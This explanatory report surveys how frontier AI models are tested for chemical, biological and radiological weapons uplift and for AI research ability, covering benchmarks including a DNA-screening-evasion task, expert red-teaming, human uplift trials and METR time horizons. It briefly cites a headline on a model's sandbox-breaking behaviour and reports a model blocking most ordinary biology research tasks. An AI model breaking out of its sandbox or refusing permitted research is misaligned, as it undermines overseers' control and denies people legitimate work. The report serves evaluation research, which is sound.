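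An easier answer format can hide a model's progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found an example in OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single correct option, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1. Anyone relying on those figures would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1. But on the stricter version, SecureBio measured 44 per cent for o3 and 35 per cent for o1. SecureBio recommended the stricter version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was not ignoring advice.

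The table gives the best score that any of the thirteen open-weight models achieved on each of seven tests in Reflection AI's report.

| Test | What the model does | Human reference | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry | Answers 408 four-option questions | None | 78.2% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Selects all correct statements in 200 questions on routine laboratory work | 33% | 59.3% |
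| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | The same, in 107 questions | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | The same, in 100 questions on pathogens of biosecurity concern | 31% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | Writes answers to 96 advanced research questions | 14% | 47.9% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | Completes 10 design tasks as an agent | None | 100% |
| ABC-Bench, screening evasion | Completes 10 design tasks as an agent | None | 46.2% |

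Some of the human figures overstate expert performance. SecureBio says only that the median expert scored below 33 per cent on the molecular biology test and below 31 per cent on the pathogen test. Those experts also answered only questions in their own fields, whereas the models answered all of them.

Whether these tests are saturated depends on what a developer uses them for. All thirteen models beat the human reference on both the molecular biology test and the pathogen test, so neither test can rule out expert-level knowledge in a model as strong as these. The pathogen test also hardly ranks the leading models, since the top five are within one percentage point of each other. None of them scores above 61 per cent, so a test can stop being useful for ruling out danger long before any model gets full marks. World-Class Biology still separates the models better, but the best score on it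 is more than three times the human reference.

### Written answers, expert judgement and design software

Some tests require the model to write its own answer, because people planning an experiment don't have a list of statements to choose from. OpenAI's report on o3 included long written questions on biological risk and laboratory-protocol questions that OpenAI had converted from multiple choice to make them more realistic. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included long virology tasks from SecureBio.

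Paying specialists to mark thousands of such answers is expensive. For each question in World-Class Biology, experts wrote a reference explanation and listed what a good answer must contain and which scientific errors to look for. Reflection AI then had three AI models mark each response against this material and used the majority verdict. This is much cheaper, but an AI marker may accept a fluent mistake that a specialist would catch. Even a correct answer doesn't show whether anyone could carry it out in a laboratory.

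In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length, follow up its mistakes and judge how much it would contribute to a serious weapons project. They can examine things that are hard to put in a question set, such as whether the model chooses a sensible strategy or indicates when its answers are uncertain. They judge the model against what they would expect from a colleague, not an answer key, so the results depend heavily on who takes part. A specialist's success in getting help from a model is also weak evidence of how a novice would fare.

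Some weapons-relevant work takes place entirely on a computer, so testers can watch an agent do it. An agent is a model that can run programs and act on the results over many steps. In one task from SecureBio's Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench), the agent divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin, and a program checks the result. Three of the thirteen models passed on every completed attempt, and eleven solved all ten sequences at least once, so this test is saturated.

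The other ABC-Bench task tests whether an agent can defeat the screening software meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. A jury of AI models marked the attempts, and the best average score was 46.2 per cent. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, averaged 27.9 per cent, but 51.6 per cent when only the best of its three attempts at each sequence counted. Someone with time to retry might get closer to the higher figure if they could tell which attempt was best. Beam also often tried approaches that the marking scheme did not recognise, and received little or no credit for them.

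Nobody orders or assembles any DNA in these tests, so success on the computer doesn't show that a supplier would accept the order or that the pieces would join. Ten sequences are also too few to support strong conclusions about others. And a developer who tests only general-purpose models may miss more specialised ones. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that adversaries can obtain weapons-relevant abilities from small, task-specific systems that run on widely available hardware, although their examples come from military targeting rather than biology.

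### Turning scores into a statement about a threshold

Red-teaming can show that a dangerous ability exists, but without a comparison group it cannot show how much a model helps non-experts in general. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, 2026) proposes answering that question with rules set in advance. The rules specify who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the study covers and how large an improvement must be before it matters.

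Unlike the tests described so far, this one needs participants. The researchers recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training to write plans for hypothetical attacks. Some used only a search engine, some had access to the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. This let the researchers test separately whether the model helps people create a plan and whether it helps them improve one. A panel of 67 experts rated the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which had been written or revised with the model's help.

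The central criterion is material uplift. On at least one measure, the improvement must be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level and cover at least a tenth of the measure's range, in both comparisons. If experts give plans made without the model an average 12 per cent chance of success, plans made with it would need to average at least 22 per cent. The researchers also apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, because many comparisons will produce some differences by chance. With twenty comparisons, each would have to be significant at the 0.25 per cent level.

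Three further criteria apply:

- Experts rate at least 10 per cent of the sampled material as expert-level instruction.
- In more than 70 per cent of the assisted plans, the model gave technical instructions, which the researchers detect with a keyword search.
- The experts' average estimates of success exceed a rate derived from historical attempts at such attacks.

A model exceeds the overall threshold only if it meets all four criteria. The model in the study, which had not yet been released, did so only for radiological weapons. It gave expert-level instruction in every domain, from 19 per cent of the rated material in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry, and scored 96 per cent or more on the keyword criterion in every domain. Because it met those two criteria throughout, the overall result in each domain depended on material uplift and the estimates of success. Gupta and colleagues report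 that, after further training and changes to the content filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Fixing a rule beforehand stops a developer from changing the standard after seeing the scores. But under this demanding rule, a model that greatly helped people write a plan from scratch and did nothing for those who already had one would not count as providing material uplift, even though an attacker needs only one of these kinds of help. With 35 to 49 people in each group and a strict statistical correction, the study could also miss a moderate effect. Its negative finding for biology is therefore weaker evidence than its positive finding for radiological weapons.

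### What the STREAM standard asks developers to disclose

Outsiders can check judgements like these only if developers explain how they tested. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and produced a list of 28 things that a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. They fall into six groups:

- **Relevance:** the threat model the test bears on, the results that would rule a danger in or out, and an example question with an answer.
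- **Marking:** the number and type of questions, how the developer created the marking criteria, and how well human markers agreed or an automatic marker matched them.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, any safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to bring out its full ability.
- **Results:** typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and the effect of changing the conditions.
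- **Comparison:** who the human participants were and how they performed, or why human scores would be unsuitable.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, predictions for future models, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that if publishing a detail could help an attacker, the developer should instead show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement. They stress that STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, which can be complete even when the test is badly designed.

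Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports met even the minimum for seven of the 23 criteria they summarised. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the evidence that would have changed the developer's mind. Anthropic, for example, used 33 private questions on biological weapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans.

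Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues then added published human scores and found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Even so, a reader who sees the human scores would conclude that the model performs around expert level, rather than only that it is a modest improvement on last year's model.

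### How Anthropic judges known and novel weapons

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. The CB-1 judgement began with the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The model's scores had risen so far that Anthropic could no longer rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training make weapons, so the company applied stronger protections as a precaution. It now applies such protections more widely, and its *Transparency Hub* says that it treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is firmer, stating that Anthropic judges the model to have them.

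These protections also hinder ordinary biologists. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Anthropic's newest model, still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Claude Opus 5. Organisations that want the less restricted version must apply through a verification programme.

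CB-2 is harder to test because few people have the expertise that the model would have to replace. The contents page of Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists two automated tests, one on designing RNA sequences and one on predicting whether the protein shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will package properly. Both tests are proxies for specialist design skill.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mostly on red-teaming with experts and non-experts. The model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance, and Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that it was below CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that this is probably right. But the reviewers note that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that only three gave feedback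 on chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic did not bring out the model's full ability on the RNA task. Human participants had two to three hours, at an estimated wage of $150 to $250 an hour. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), which cost about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times as many resources. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing, so the reviewers ask Anthropic to show how the score changes as the budget grows. They also object that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risk, although it had given other evaluators a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers.

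Anthropic was already less confident by June. The card for Mythos 5, in the copy titled *Claude Fable 5*, calls the finding that the model had not reached CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.

By August Anthropic had also changed the threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such groups and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The help that Anthropic found in June might have crossed the old threshold. The new wording describes more precisely what an evaluator should look for, but a model can now give serious help with novel weapons and still be below the threshold, so "CB-2 not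 reached" does not mean that there is little risk.

### Why nuclear and radiological tests are scarce

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has biological, chemical and cybersecurity parts but no nuclear one. STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, and Reflection AI's framework has no category for nuclear or radiological weapons.

Anthropic says it concentrated on biological weapons at first because of how much harm they could do. McCaslin and colleagues say developers also seem to agree more about thresholds for chemical and biological misuse than about many others. University scientists can openly write and mark questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, because vaccine research needs much the same skills. But much nuclear knowledge is secret, so serious tests depend largely on classified work with government, and the public learns little about the questions or the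 scores.

The study by Gupta and colleagues is a rare public exception, but its nuclear scenario was about acquiring and smuggling material, so its finding of no meaningful uplift there is not evidence about a model's knowledge of weapon design. The study's one confirmed case of uplift was in the radiological domain, which has hardly any public tests, and this is a good reason to doubt that developers have been testing all the right areas.

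### Whether knowledge is the obstacle

Sceptics argue that all these tests measure access to information that was never scarce, since instructions are available in books and journals. They say the real obstacle is a lack of tacit skill, the practical know-how that scientists learn in the lab and seldom write down.

The troubleshooting tests partly answer this objection, because they cover this kind of practical knowledge and models outscore experts on them. But the test questions clearly describe what went wrong. A novice may not notice the fault, or may describe it so badly that the model diagnoses a different one. The model also cannot give a novice the manual skill that the work requires.

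Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, question whether tacit skill is much of a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and argue that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome the barrier, but not how often people would do so, and growing a virus requires different skills from making an explosive.

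*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's move from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it "meaningfully" expands harmful capabilities, which ultimately calls for trials with human participants.

Leading models can match or beat specialists on written questions about laboratory work, but even the developers who report such scores accept that they do not prove a model would help in a real laboratory. Developers disagree about how to respond to these scores. Anthropic restricts its models because it can no longer rule out that they would give novices serious help. Reflection AI's Beam scored highest of the thirteen models on the human pathogen test, at almost twice the expert reference, yet the company rated its biological risk as "Limited" and released the weights. It reasoned, partly from a small trial with novices, that Beam adds nothing material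 to what comparable open-weight models already provide. This may be true of each release, but if every developer compares its model only with its rivals' latest ones, the knowledge available to an attacker can keep growing without any company finding that its own model made a difference.

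## Trials of what people can do with a model's help

Besides testing a model with question sets and expert red-teaming, researchers can run an uplift trial, which tests the people using the model. They randomly assign volunteers to a group that can use the model or a control group that can use only the internet. They then give everyone the same safe task and compare how many in each group succeed.

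### How an uplift trial works

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start. If volunteers could choose their group, the most motivated might all pick the one with the model, and that group would do better even if the model were useless.

In some trials the proxy task is to write a plan, which experts mark, and in others it is laboratory work with harmless materials. The people judging the results shouldn't know which group produced them, because their opinion of AI could affect their marks. Before the experts read the attack plans in the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues had staff remove any remark that revealed a model's involvement.

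The effect a trial measures depends on what the control group can use. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices complete a task with textbooks alone, 10 with the internet, 18 with last year's model and 20 with this year's. Novices with the new model succeed four times as often as those with textbooks and twice as often as those with the internet, but only a ninth more often than those with last year's model. A company that wants to know whether one more release matters would choose last year's model as the comparison, while a government that wants to know how far AI has changed the danger would choose the internet without AI.

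In most trials so far, the control group has had only the internet. Anthropic has argued that a model, unlike a website, can help in real time when someone has trouble with an unfamiliar process, and this kind of control group tests whether such help makes a difference. But an attacker could also email a specialist or post a question on a forum. If the control group is not allowed to do this, the trial compares the model with reading and watching videos, and may overstate what the model adds.

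### Trials of written plans

Gupta and colleagues summarise trials that OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in early 2024, using models that are now long out of date. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

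OpenAI recruited 50 experts and 50 students and compared using GPT-4 and the web with using the web alone. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The uplift was mild at most, and it was not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

Anthropic's 2025 trial was the first of these to find a large difference. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the necessary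 steps. Gupta and colleagues report that participants with Claude Opus 4 performed 2.53 times as well as the control group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 performed 1.70 times as well.

These ratios compare marks, not success rates. A plan with half its steps right may earn twice the marks of one with a quarter right, even though both would fail. The groups were also so small that one or two unusually able people could have noticeably shifted an average.

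In a later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Gupta and colleagues gave novices the kinds of biology questions that developers put to models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took multiple-choice and written tests over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. The researchers report that access to models made the novices 4.16 times as accurate. But the models often scored higher on their own than the novices did using them, so the novices failed to draw out some of the models' ability.

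### The laboratory trial of 2025

All of those tasks took place on paper or on a screen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices on hands-on tasks. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology.

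The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician assigned 77 of them to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The internet group could watch videos and read papers and forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines. They also blocked email and messaging. Neither group received a written procedure or technical guidance from staff.

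The five tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measure an amount of RNA. Before the trial, the researchers registered its main outcome as completion of the core sequence, which consisted of growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers shuffled the samples from both groups together before the staff who measured them saw any.

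In the model group, 4 of the 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The model group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference at the usual level (p = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125, so the result is suggestive at best.

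Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a roughly 85 per cent probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered. Still, the group with AI access also got further through the procedures, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

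### How much 153 people can show

The trial was too small to detect even a substantial effect on the core sequence. Five people in the internet group completed it, so 13 in the model group would have had to do so for the difference to be significant on the researchers' test. That is 17 per cent of the model group, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂:

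n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (80 per cent power). For a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or roughly 320 people in each group. Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, not for harm, which lowers the requirement to about 250, but they had fewer than 80.

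From pilot work, the researchers expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. They calculate that, at the completion rate they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

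The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. The 95 per cent interval for the model group's completion rate runs from about 2 to 13 per cent. Specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had expected 27 per cent of the group, or about 21 people, to finish, but four did. Most novices did not complete the work within eight weeks, even with help from models that beat virologists on written questions.

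The participants' accounts suggest why. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a novice was unlikely to notice. About 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so simply using them more might not have helped.

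### The dispute over what the result means

Some people read the trial as a sign that physical work remains a strong barrier. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts it with a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. (If 10 per cent succeed without a model, about 34 per cent succeed with one.) CSIS points out that this result concerned writing a protocol, not producing a virus, and that progress in biology generally depends on access to materials and laboratories. It thinks AI may matter more to a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider than to a novice, who lacks much of what they already have.

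One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

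Others object that the trial is weak evidence about the models of 2026 or more capable users. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, could not study the tasks at home, and had eight weeks, while a determined attacker could practise for a year. But the researchers also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into separate tasks, so even the nine people who finished had not shown they could run such a project alone.

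The trial had too little statistical power to rule out a doubling, but that is no reason to think one occurred. The age of the models is a stronger objection, because newer models might no longer make mistakes such as giving wrong DNA sequences.

Trials with 2026 models give this objection some support, although they tested writing. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. It checked the protocols for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete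 protocol, and the best still had two critical failures.

Small groups make comparisons like these unreliable. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people using its successor. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours of work, so the difference may be due to the extra day or to chance. In five further runs, Mythos Preview wrote the protocol alone and averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists it had helped. If that result holds up, trials with people may add little to cheaper tests of the model alone for written work, and the main reason to run them would be to study laboratory work.

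### Why trials arrive late

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. This is comparable to the cost of written tests, which METR estimates at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, particularly people who can run day-to-day operations. A trial large enough to detect a doubling would need about 640 people. It would cost around $8 million if costs rose in proportion to its size, but probably less, because METR says most of the costs are fixed.

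Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, and by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Companies therefore cannot use a trial of this kind to decide whether to release the model being tested. METR proposes running one every six months instead, to check whether the quicker tests that companies use for each release still predict what people can do. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do once anyone can download the model's weights.

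Ethical limits also affect what a trial can measure. An ethics board approved the laboratory trial, and participants gave informed consent and received hourly pay. The researchers chose harmless materials and unrelated tasks so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. Trials closer to real weapons work can use fewer of these safeguards, and researchers can publish less about them. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publishing the laboratory trial before authorising publication. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on that board, although Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

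Few companies had reported trials of their own by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

### What would settle the matter

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and well-practised users would show whether old models or inexperience explain the result. The new trial would not need to be much larger if the effect is big. METR gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a finding that would matter for policy. With a baseline of 6.6 per cent, a trial with about 80 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an uplift of that size. Adding a third group that used mid-2025 models would show how much more uplift the newer models provide.

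Another null result from a trial of that size would not rule out a doubling of the success rate. To rule one out, researchers would need either several hundred people in each group or a task at which more of the control group succeed. If 30 per cent of the control group succeeded with the internet alone, about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling. But an easier task would be less like making a weapon, so the results would be weaker evidence about the danger.

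Even a decisive result for novices would not show how much models help trained scientists. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and researchers have no established procedure to judge novel work against. It wants pilot studies to start now so the methods are ready when they are needed.

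## Testing whether a model can do AI research

Evaluators can test a model's capacity for self-improvement on real AI research tasks, because speeding up a training program is harmless, unlike growing a virus. The results are hard to grade, so most of these tests use tasks that produce a number a computer can check. The main dispute is whether such tasks are close enough to research.

### Turning a research task into a scored environment

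RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, has seven problems in machine-learning engineering (described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Two involve making a training script run faster and writing a fast routine for a graphics chip. Three are about lowering a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The last two involve turning the old model GPT-2 into a usable chatbot and getting GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems.

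The agent receives instructions, starting files and a computer, and a program scores what it submits. For the training script, the score depends on the logarithm of the running time, so cutting eight minutes to four counts as much as cutting four to two. One of the loss problems comes closer to testing scientific judgement. The agent must predict the best balance between a model's size and its number of training steps for a run at least 50 times larger than any it is allowed to do, so it has to design small experiments and extrapolate from them.

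METR set the human baseline by giving skilled professionals eight hours on each problem and telling them to score as high as they could. In METR's later work, a model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. These people could use AI tools, so the passing score may be higher than it would have been with unaided experts.

The time allowed affects whether AI agents or human experts score higher on RE-Bench. When the benchmark came out, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts if both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. The agents tried ideas quickly but gained less from extra time.

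Two other tests from that period are now mainly of historical interest. MLE-bench (2024) tests an agent on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a data-science competition website, and compares its results with the human leaderboards. The best system at launch earned a medal in about 17 per cent of the contests. PaperBench (2025) requires an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent at launch earned 21 per cent of the marks, but the models behind both scores are long out of date.

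### METR's time horizon

Each of these benchmarks has its own scale, and each saturates. METR wanted one scale that could cover both very weak and very strong models, so it chose to measure tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent.

The original suite had 170 tasks. They were the seven from RE-Bench, 97 software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and 66 that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. People with relevant expertise made more than 800 timed attempts, and METR took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of each task. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Its researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI agent tried every task about eight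 times.

METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. With logarithms to base 2, the curve is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people time t. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. That happens when t equals h, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

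On the original suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks 289 minutes long and an 80 per cent chance at 27 minutes. The longer tasks are 10.7 times the length of the shorter ones, or 3.42 doublings. Over that range, the odds of success fall from four to one to even, and the log-odds fall from 1.39 to zero. Each doubling of task length therefore lowers the log-odds by 1.39 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.4, which cuts the odds by about a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has a 60 per cent chance of completing a 2.4-hour task and a 40 per cent chance of completing a 9.6-hour task.

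A curve this flat makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely. If METR overestimated the success rate by ten percentage points around the middle of the curve, its estimate of the horizon would be about twice as long as it should be. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not think the upper end reflected the model's real ability, but the suite had too few long tasks to rule it out.

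*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explores the idea that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, so its chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. In that case, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The actual figure was 27 minutes, so the model failed short tasks more often than a constant risk would predict, given how well it did on long ones.

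The relevant success rate depends on how the agent is used. A rate of 50 per cent may be enough for a researcher who can check the agent's work and run it again. But an agent that must complete ten steps in a row, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, will complete all ten only about 11 per cent of the time.

### What the human hours mean

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against a mistake people often make, which is to read a time horizon as the time an agent can work unattended. The hours refer to how long a task takes a person, and an agent may finish a five-hour task in minutes. A five-hour horizon also doesn't make a model equal to a person with five hours. When METR applied its method to its human testers, their horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR thinks this figure is too low because its payments encouraged people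 to give up early and move on.

METR's results also depend on whose working time it measures. On a handful of real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. If that ratio held generally, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 289 minutes would correspond to between 16 minutes and an hour of work by someone who already knew the project.

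Critics have found the growth rate of time horizons more robust than the individual horizon estimates. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

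Equal multiples of human time may also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model could progress quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range without any sudden gain in ability, so short bursts in the trend call for caution.

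### Where the readings stand

In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its suite that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. By its February progress report, METR (2026) already considered the larger suite nearly saturated.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June, it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust.

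Estimates above 16 hours are poor because a small change in a model's success rate on long tasks can change its estimated horizon a lot. If a model has the same slope as Opus 4.5 and completes 60 per cent of 16-hour tasks, its estimated horizon is 32 hours. If it completes 70 per cent, the estimate rises to about 68 hours. With only a few dozen long tasks, chance in which ones METR included could easily account for that ten-point difference. A result of "at least 16 hours" therefore shows that a model is strong, but gives little idea of how it compares with a model at 20 or 60 hours.

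METR has responded partly by using a few difficult tasks instead of one summary number. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested it for ten working days on five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested how well Opus 5.5 could judge conceptual arguments.

On 20 November METR published a larger update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities but weaker performance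 on work that requires judgement.

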